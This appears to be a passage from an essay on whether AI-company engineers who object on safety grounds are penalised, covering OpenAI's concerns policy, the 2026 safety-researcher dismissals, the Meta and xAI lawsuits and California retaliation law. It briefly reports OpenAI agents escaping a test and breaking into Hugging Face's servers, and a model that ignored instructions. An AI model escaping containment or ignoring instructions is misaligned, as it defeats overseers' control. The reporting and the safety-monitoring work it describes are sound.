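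Other accounts agree, though they are weaker evidence. *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, an essay by the software company Warp, calls launching something new one of the best ways to get promoted, and blames this for competing new products and neglected old ones. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former senior employee said in 2024 that anyone who wanted a promotion had "to launch" and "to land" a product. Landing a product means that its release goes smoothly and the company has a plan for problems. In principle, needing to land a product gives an ambitious manager a reason to listen to warnings, at least about harms that would show up before the promotion decision. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee, and that they misrepresented how it launches AI products. The reply, as quoted, doesn't address promotion.

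Google has changed its review system since Lynch left. Fortune reported that Google kept two rounds of promotions a year when it moved to yearly reviews in 2022, and Krouse and Efrati wrote that the new system made promotion easier. Google said the system focused on employees' development, learning and progression. These changes and the later increase in top ratings don't show whether a well-founded delay counts as "impact". Google could check by counting how many of its last hundred successful promotion cases were based on something the candidate stopped or postponed.

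### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that ethics-focused positions such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, the kind of job these studies examined, fell from 58% of "Responsible Tech" jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew. The shift toward compliance may give the remaining staff more power, since legal arguments worked best in 2023, but it may also narrow what they can object to.

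The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes a more recent study, based on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily identify ethical risks, but described deadline pressure and rewards that favoured speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, the lead researcher, said they worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The university's announcement doesn't specify the professional consequences, how many engineers took part or whether any worked at a frontier lab. The team plans a larger survey.

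There is even less evidence from inside the frontier labs. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees who raise concerns, says it has evidence that many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what they know about raising concerns, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. It was still open in June 2026, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

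Even if AIWI's survey gets good results, readers may not learn whether one lab's staff trust its channels more than another's, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies. Checking whether staff are actually penalized for dissent would also require personnel records, since the survey could show only whether they expect to be.

Low awareness would not be surprising. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed a score of 0 for training staff and managers on whistleblowing, though a 0 could mean only that a company has published no evidence of training. Three companies scored 10 for explicitly protecting people who report violations of the company's safety commitments, and the other five scored 0, but even explicit protections do little for engineers who don't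 know about them.

### From ethics staff to an engineer who objects once

The three interview studies are fairly good evidence that ethics work earned little credit at large technology companies, because participants described the same obstacles across different years and many employers. The evidence that objecting lowers a person's rating is much weaker, because few participants said so and nobody checked whether it was true.

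The participants were also not typical. Fewer than 17% of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy, so the study may equally have missed the people with the most to fear.

The evidence includes almost nothing from managers. A director whom the researchers call Siva said there had been no need to consult the company's fairness team and that problems rarely surfaced near a launch, because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.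 So at some companies, the people who decide on launches may have ignored ethics staff without resenting them.

Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that people in ethical AI were "literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Their managers expect objections, but ethics staff have few launches of their own to show at review time. An engineer who objects once, by arguing for finishing a hacking test, has a year of ordinary work to show and can even list the delayed release as an accomplishment. However, engineers aren't hired to object, so a manager who accepts a warning from the ethics team as part of the process may take the same warning from an engineer as a lack of commitment.

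## OpenAI: the policy on raising concerns and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI bans retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns, but its published policy excludes performance management from the ban. The policy therefore directly affects how managers may rate employees who object. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers who had spoken openly about the dangers of AI. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, while one of the three said they had lost their jobs for putting safety first. The dismissals matter mainly because they affect what the remaining staff expect to happen to them if they raise concerns.

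### Exit agreements, leaks and an open letter in 2024

OpenAI's earlier disputes with its staff were about stock and secrecy. Until May 2024, people who left the company could lose their vested equity, meaning stock they had already earned, if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed this while covering resignations from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarises that coverage. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and dropped the provision.

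That threat applied to people on their way out, so dropping the provision did nothing to protect the rating of an objector who stayed.

OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers that April for alleged leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, relied on one person with knowledge of the matter and could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Hemmadi (2024) in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*.

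Aschenbrenner gave another version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast two months later. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail. He also said the company had told him he would have received only a warning if he had not sent board members a memo criticising its security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. The same disagreement arose again in 2026, when the company cited a breach of confidentiality and the employee cited an objection made shortly before.

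Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Kokotajlo used "chilling effect" loosely to describe limits on publication, which can silence researchers even if nobody has been punished.

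In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. They asked for vested benefits to be protected but made no specific request about ratings, promotions or bonuses.

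### What OpenAI counts as retaliation

OpenAI published a revised policy in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) did not list the changes in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the wording on performance management was new.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines retaliation as any adverse action taken against an employee for using the policy, or taken to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. Its examples include trying to dismiss the employee, demotion, a cut in responsibilities, harassment, and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. The examples do not include low ratings, smaller bonuses or improvement plans, and the definition ends with the sentence "Retaliation does not include honest feedback or performance management."

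A manager could read that sentence in two ways. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that managers may criticise an objector's other work. Lowering a rating because of an objection would still be an adverse action, and therefore retaliation. On a broad reading, every rating is performance management, so no rating can be retaliation. The word "honest" clearly applies to feedback, but it is unclear whether it also applies to performance management, and OpenAI defines neither term.

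The narrow reading fits the rest of the policy better, since the definition starts with "any adverse action" and the ban would do little if a manager could get around it with a rating. But an employee who complained about a rating would have to persuade an investigator to accept that reading, and the manager could quote the exclusion.

Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI's definition can apply to a manager with a grudge but gives little protection to an engineer whose manager has sincerely misjudged an objection. Burris's experiments suggest that a manager can honestly think less of someone who objects. In the invented case, the manager might sincerely write that the engineer "lost sight of the team's goals" in November. That would be honest feedback, even if the only evidence for it were the argument about the hacking test.

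OpenAI also expects employees to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". The advice is reasonable, but it gives a manager more grounds for criticism. An engineer who finds a serious problem two days before a release may look late, even if the test finished only that morning. One who says the model isn't ready, without offering a way to keep the release date, may not sound constructive.

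The policy protects an employee who raises a safety concern in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe it needs more attention, even if they turn out to be wrong. But a manager can still count a mistaken warning as poor judgement in the next review, and the policy does not explain how to distinguish that from punishment.

Under OpenAI's policy, managers must listen to concerns, take them seriously, pass them on promptly and make people feel safe to speak up. The policy includes no guidance on how to rate an employee whose objection delayed a release, and it does not require anyone else to look at that rating. The manager therefore decides whether the delay was an achievement or a failure.

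### Why an employer would want the exclusion

OpenAI's policy doesn't explain the exclusion, but an employer could make a decent case for it. Managers need to be able to tell employees who have raised concerns that their code is poor or that they miss deadlines. If every low rating that followed a concern counted as retaliation, managers might avoid criticising anyone who had raised one, and an employee who expected a low rating would have a reason to raise a concern just before the review.

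Low ratings would also often follow safety concerns by coincidence. Suppose a company gives low ratings to 100 of its 1,000 employees, and 50 employees raise safety concerns during the year. If the concerns have no effect on ratings, about five of those 50 will still get a low rating. All five might suspect retaliation even though their managers had done nothing wrong.

The exclusion can also hide a problem at the same invented company. If 12 of the 50 got low ratings, something would probably be wrong, because chance alone would produce a number that high only about three times in a thousand. But each of the 12 managers could defend their own decision as performance management, and an investigator who looked at one case at a time might agree with all of them.

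A narrower exclusion would address most of the employer's worry. OpenAI could exempt only performance management that is unrelated to the concern. Managers could then criticise poor code but not lower a rating because of the objection itself. Managers and employees would still argue about whether a rating reflected the work or the objection, but the employee could at least raise the question.

An engineer choosing between labs has reason to care whether the others make the same exception. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 scores for protecting people who report broken safety commitments don't show whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI do, because a company can promise such protection and still treat performance ratings as a separate matter.

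### A safety concern gets a review instead of an investigation

OpenAI sends reports of misconduct and concerns about AI safety down different paths. Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI describes the two processes as follows:

| | Report of misconduct | AI safety concern |
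|---|---|---|
| First reply | Aims to reply within 2 business days | No time given |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, often with the personnel department | The compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| News for the employee | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
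| Later check on the employee | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some types of case | None mentioned |

The compliance team may conclude that the right people have already considered the concern and made a business decision. It may also pass the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

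It makes sense to handle safety concerns differently. When an engineer argues that a hacking test needs three more weeks, usually nobody has broken a rule, and interviewing the release manager as a suspect would make future arguments more bitter. Experts can discuss whether the test matters without deciding who is at fault. But the engineer then doesn't get the deadlines or the possible later check that come with an investigation.

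Some facts could lead to either process. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous model capabilities, as an example of a safety concern. It also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer's team forgot a required test, the engineer has a safety concern, but skipping the test knowingly could be misconduct. The engineer may not know which happened, and it would be risky to start by accusing colleagues of skipping the test on purpose in order to get a formal investigation.

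An employee who is punished for raising a safety concern can report the retaliation as misconduct, which leads to an investigation. But if the employee reports a low rating as retaliation, the investigator would have to apply the definition that excludes performance management.

In certain types of case, including complaints of retaliation, discrimination and harassment, OpenAI may check in with the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. A performance review may come after that check. Suppose the engineer complains of retaliation in November and the investigation closes on 10 December. The check would fall between 9 and 24 January. If OpenAI followed GitLab's 2026 timetable, employees would still be writing their self-assessments then, and managers would finish calibration in March. The engineer could truthfully report in January that nothing bad had happened, and get a low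 rating two months later. OpenAI invites employees to report retaliation at any time, so the engineer could still complain, but would have to raise the matter unless the follow-up lasted long enough to cover the rating.

OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns through normal channels, such as research discussions and launch meetings, because the concerns often need a lot of context. Most will therefore reach a manager long before they reach the compliance team. If a concern goes no further than the manager, the company may have no separate record that the employee raised it. The compliance team tracks the concerns employees bring to it, so reporting to that team could give the employee a dated record.

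Employees can also use the Integrity Line, a reporting channel that opened in April 2024 and accepts anonymous reports around the clock. OpenAI says it cannot access data that would identify the sender. Anonymity should protect an employee's rating well when many people could have raised the concern. It works less well for an engineer who argued about the hacking test in three meetings, because a manager who hears that someone has reported the test could guess who it was. An engineer who stays anonymous also cannot ask for credit in a review if the warning proves right.

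### What staff were willing to say in 2026

Despite the gaps in the policy, many OpenAI employees criticised the industry in public in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Roughly a third of the signatories, 394 people, were from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter that the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published in October.

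Some OpenAI employees went further under their own names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes several posts from September. Mikita Balesni, who worked on testing whether models behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Jasmine Wang, a manager on the safety team, warned about how fast companies were moving towards AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, wrote of being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

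Korbak's post is good evidence that at least one employee felt free to criticise the company on 11 September. It is weaker evidence about performance reviews, because signing a petition with 393 colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and a general warning about AI doesn't threaten any particular manager's release date. An employee who posts about human extinction could still hesitate to ask for three more weeks of testing.

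Employees also raised specific concerns inside the company, according to a letter that 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent Altman in October. Constantin (2026) describes the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that tests needed to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months after the warning, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

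If that account is right, the two employees were willing to object and executives listened, but put the release schedule first. Later evidence gives the employees' warning some support. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the episode, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those monitors knowing what had gone wrong, so the replay doesn't prove that better monitoring in the spring would have worked as well. Constantin does not report how OpenAI later rated the two employees. Even if nobody was punished, the executives' reported answer could discourage other staff from objecting.

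In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1, which it found unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions. The Straits Times does not report whether an employee's objection played a part, and a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so the decision may have had little to do with safety dissent.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs about three weeks after Korbak's post. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 1 October, and OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals". The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

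The three had done sensitive work. Korbak and Balesni took part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, the ability to follow a model's reasoning and notice when it plans something harmful. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

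Each gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out of the building.

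Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues say the executive had granted the access for recruiting. When Wang no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and again asked to have the access removed.

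ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter says that board members and executives knew about Balesni's talks with other companies, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

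The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article in September about the monitorability of OpenAI's latest models. They said the article had undermined their work. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

OpenAI disputed their version on 9 October. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the specific breaches and, as Forlini reports, did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR. This seems to conflict with what Korbak says OpenAI told him, and with the report in The Straits Times a week earlier, which said the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

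The two sides disagree most directly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI said that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work, and that they had followed the norms of the time.

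The January policy gives each side some support. OpenAI lists improper system access, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct, so the researchers had notice that they could be dismissed for such things. But the policy gives no guidance to an employee whose job is to share information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI promises to protect people who report to outside authorities such as regulators, the police and Congress, and METR is none of these. For staff in the European Union, an appendix adds that the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances, for example when an internal report has not led to timely action.

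Later in October, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

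Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. Someone leaking secrets would have good reason to use them, but so would someone who liked privacy. Their deletion also removes a record that might have cleared the sender. An employer that handles dangerous technology can reasonably forbid them for work, whatever they contain.

Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were troublesome. Public criticism alone doesn't easily explain why the company chose these three, given that hundreds of their colleagues had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated similar breaches by employees who hadn't objected to anything. If it usually just warned them, the researchers' suspicion would be much better supported.

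The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a reason for dismissal. Constantin reports that they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary by the radio station KFGO. As with the October dismissals, the order of events alone can't show which side is right.

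### How a dismissal differs from a low rating

The October dismissals provide little evidence about performance reviews at OpenAI. The company accused the three researchers of specific acts that broke its rules, whereas a low rating is a judgement of months of work compared with that of colleagues and can be given without any rule being broken. The researchers don't mention ratings in their letter. They held important roles until shortly before they left, which suggests that managers had thought well of their work, though it doesn't show that they had good ratings.

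Protecting objectors' ratings would therefore not have saved these jobs, because an employee with excellent ratings can still be dismissed after a misconduct investigation. A company could also give its critics low ratings year after year without ever dismissing one. OpenAI's policy is stricter about dismissal than about ratings. Its first example of retaliation is trying to dismiss someone for raising a concern, so an employee who could prove that motive would have a clear case under the policy. An employee with a low rating would first have to show that the exclusion did not apply.

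Dismissals are also much more visible than low ratings. Reporters and members of Congress ask why when OpenAI removes three safety researchers. But if an engineer gets a low rating after arguing about a test, perhaps only the engineer and a few managers know, and the engineer may not be sure of the reason. The public record therefore probably contains a far larger share of the dismissals than of the low ratings, so a lack of known cases involving ratings at OpenAI is weak evidence that there are none.

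The dismissals may still influence what people say at work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled them had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". That would be a chilling effect in the strict sense, but the evidence comes from people who had just lost their jobs and had reason to interpret events pessimistically. They also knew their colleagues well, however. Wang said publicly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

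A small fear of dismissal can deter an engineer from objecting about as much as a larger fear of a low rating. Suppose an engineer thinks that objecting adds a 1% chance of dismissal, and that dismissal would cost them a year's stock, which averaged $1.5 million at OpenAI in 2025. The expected cost of objecting is 1% of $1.5 million, or $15,000. In the earlier invented example, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a low rating had an expected cost of $20,000. The 1% is a guess, as the engineer's own estimate would be.

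Clear rules could lower that estimate for most staff. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the company had explained which acts led to the dismissals, an engineer who objected only in internal meetings might have concluded that the dismissals had nothing to do with them. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for not giving details about former employees. But an engineer who hears only that three critics broke the company's trust has to guess whether the Signal chats or the criticism led to the dismissals.

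## Meta, xAI and the legal test for a punitive rating

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, says Meta lowered his performance ratings because he warned about weak protection of users' data. A federal judge dismissed his lawsuit in March 2026 without deciding whether that was true. Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him for pressing safety concerns, sued in June 2026. His account is so far only an allegation.

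California's test for retaliation favours employees, but it applies only to reports that the law protects. Employees have to show that such a report played some part in a decision that harmed them, and the employer must then prove that it would have made the same decision without the report. An engineer who argues that a legal product is dangerous may not have made a protected report.

### Attaullah Baig's ratings at WhatsApp

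Baig joined Meta's WhatsApp in 2021 after working on security at PayPal and Capital One. He calls himself its former head of security, but Meta told SecurityWeek that he was a software engineering manager. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, his main claims were that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers took over the accounts of 100,000 users a day.

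He says his bosses threatened him for years over these warnings. According to CyberScoop, Baig alleges that his rating fell to "Needs Support" and that later ratings specifically cited his security complaints as a reason for a lower score. Frank on Fraud (2025), a blog that summarised his account, gives some of the later dates. The sequence runs as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Baig joins WhatsApp and, he says, soon finds serious security failures |
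| Following years | He warns his bosses, and his ratings fall |
| November 2024 | He files a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies |
| Less than two months before his dismissal | He tells Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the SEC complaint |
| One month before his dismissal | He tells Meta that he has filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor |
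| February 2025 | Meta dismisses him for poor performance |
| September 2025 | He sues Meta |
| 23 March 2026 | The judge dismisses the suit |

If Baig's ratings do cite his complaints, they are unusually direct evidence of his manager's motive. The exact wording would still matter, because a manager who writes that an employee "keeps reopening settled decisions" is criticising the objection, while one who writes that a security report had no data on how often attacks succeed is criticising the work.

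Another of Baig's allegations is ambiguous in the same way. He says executives asked him for a security report, and that his supervisor then called it "the worst doc I have seen in my life" and warned that the executives would fire him for writing it. The supervisor also allegedly threatened to withhold pay and stock. A manager might make the "worst doc" remark about any badly written report, but the threats, if the supervisor made them, are harder to explain as criticism of the writing.

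Baig also describes how performance reviews affected other people's work. According to Frank on Fraud, an engineer told Baig he couldn't work on security fixes because "this company runs on PSC", Meta's name for its review system. Baig says another team claimed to have saved $1.5 billion on text messages when the company spent far less than that on them in a year. These are one man's reports of what colleagues said and did, but they match what AI ethics staff told researchers about work that earns no credit.

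Meta denies retaliating. It said several senior engineers had independently judged Baig's work to be below expectations, according to Brussels Signal (2025). It also pointed out that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Department of Labor agency that first handles such complaints, had dismissed Baig's complaint and found no retaliation.

OSHA's finding counts in Meta's favour, since the agency had no stake in the dispute. The engineers' opinions are a check on a manager with a grudge if they read Baig's work themselves, but engineers who heard about it from his supervisor in a calibration meeting may only have repeated the supervisor's view.

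The court did not decide the lawsuit on this evidence. Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler heard Meta's motion to dismiss on 19 March 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026), and granted it four days later.

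Beeler found that Baig had not alleged enough to show that he reported a violation of SEC rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or the elements of securities or wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) explains. His reports also did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Baig could file a revised complaint.

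An engineer at an AI company could face the same obstacle. Even if a manager wrote in a review that the engineer got a lower rating for warning that a model helps hackers, the engineer would have no case under Sarbanes-Oxley unless the warning also concerned fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

### Sophie Zhang and work outside the job description

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook, as Meta was then called, on a team that dealt with fake likes and comments. Her dispute with the company was about work nobody had assigned to her, in which she found politicians using fake accounts and pages to make themselves look popular. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020 for poor performance. In 2021 she told the Guardian that the company had taken almost a year to remove a network that promoted the president of Honduras.

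By her own account, much of the political work fell outside her assigned job, and managers wanted her to focus on that job. She turned down a severance payment that would have required her not to criticise the company. Facebook told the Guardian that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities, and that its specialist teams had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts.

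Zhang may have done valuable work and also neglected the tasks on which Facebook measured her. If so, a retaliation claim would be hard to win. Her manager could point to unfinished assignments and say, quite possibly truthfully, that she would have received the same rating for spending the time on any other unassigned project.

### Devin Kim's dismissal from xAI

*Complaint, Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), by Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, describes an employee who did well at xAI until the day his job ended. It does not allege that xAI gave him a low rating or an improvement plan. Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built a platform for collecting training data that thousands of workers came to use. In December 2024, xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba.

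From that month, Kim says, he complained repeatedly that the company was devoting too little to safety. In January and July 2025 he warned that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed strengthening the tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. Ba allegedly replied to such warnings that "AI safety is useless."

Kim moved to the safety team full-time in July, after Grok praised Hitler in public posts. In August he sent the legal department a written report on Grok's discrimination against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Musk on the project. According to Kim, Musk mentioned that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models.

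Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday and said the safety project was "not working out." Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had planned to demonstrate their findings to the company's leaders around that week. Kim called Hendrycks during the dismissal meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for firing him. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing the reason. Kim also alleges that xAI acted partly to stop his stock from vesting.

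xAI and its owner SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba's side of the story is therefore missing, and Kim's main witness is not neutral. Hendrycks worked on the project with him and runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president shortly before he sued.

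The promotion is weaker evidence that xAI tolerated dissent than it looks, because Kim dates his internal complaints to December 2024 and later. xAI promoted him for building tools, at about the time he began to object. The promotion does suggest that the company valued his work nine months before Ba dismissed him. But Kim had a different job by the time of the dismissal, and Ba may have sincerely thought that the safety project was a poor use of a good engineer. Kim had also been complaining to Ba for most of a year by then. The August report and the meeting with Musk may explain why Ba acted only then.

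### How a court separates a deserved rating from a punitive one

Kim's first claim rests on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bans retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. A report to a manager with authority over the employee can count. The California Supreme Court settled how employees prove such claims in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a case about an employee with a mixed record.

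Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through Lowe's hardware stores. PPG judged him on his sales and on "market walks", in which managers watched him deal with customers and store staff. His early reviews were good, but then he missed sales targets and his scores on the walks fell. PPG put him on an improvement plan in spring 2017. Lawson alleged that his supervisor told him that spring to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson reported this twice to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but let him keep evaluating Lawson. Lawson then failed to meet the targets in his plan, and PPG dismissed him on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss.

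The trial judge used an older test, in which the employer offers a legitimate reason and the employee must prove that it is a pretext. PPG's reason was poor performance. Lawson really had missed targets, so he could hardly show that PPG had made the reason up, and he lost. The California Supreme Court held that the judge should have used the two steps in the Labor Code:

1. The employee shows that the report was a contributing factor, meaning that it played some part in the decision. The employee has to make this more likely than not.
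2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had not made the report.

Suppose an AI company scores its engineers out of 100 and gives a low rating to anyone below 60. Suppose also that the engineer who argued about the hacking test made a legally protected report, and that managers took off five points for it. If the engineer's final score is 57, it would have been 62 without the deduction, high enough to avoid the low rating, so the company should lose. If the final score is 52, it would have been 57 without the deduction, still below 60. The report contributed in both cases, but in the second the company can win by proving that it would have given the low rating anyway.

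No real review lists its deductions like this, so the standard of proof decides which side loses when the evidence is uncertain. If a jury thinks it 60% likely that the company would have given the same rating anyway, the engineer wins, because the company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence and 60% falls well short. A company that keeps one-sentence records of its performance talks may therefore lose even if the rating was fair.

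The test also applies to managers who mean no harm. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley must prove that their report contributed to the decision, but need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. This matters if, as Burris's experiments suggest, managers can sincerely misjudge people who object. A company also cannot change the legal test through its own definition of retaliation, such as OpenAI's, which excludes performance management.

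The rating still has to do real harm. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), the California Supreme Court asked whether the employer's treatment of the employee had materially affected the terms of the job, and allowed a series of smaller injuries to count together. So a low rating that halves a bonus or leads to an improvement plan is a much better basis for a claim than a critical comment. The *Lawson* court told the lower courts which test to apply but did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

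### Timing, earlier ratings and the treatment of colleagues

Employees rarely have a document in which a manager admits to punishing them, so they usually rely on circumstantial evidence, starting with the time between the report and the harm. Kim lost his job one working day after he briefed Musk, and Baig lost his about a month after he told Meta of his complaint to OSHA. Such a short interval can suggest retaliation, but a company may have an ordinary reason for the date. Meta dismissed low performers in early 2025, so February was a likely month for anyone with a poor rating to lose their job. That would explain when Baig was dismissed, but not why he had a poor rating.

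Kim's second claim relies on section 98.6 of the Labor Code. Since 2024, that section has required courts to presume retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Kim was dismissed well within 90 days of his August report.

A performance review can easily fall outside that period. If the engineer in the invented case objected on 15 November, the 90 days would end on 13 February. On GitLab's 2026 timetable, team managers would just be finishing their part of calibration then, and the final round would be in March. The engineer could still sue over a rating finalized in March, but would have to prove the connection without the presumption.

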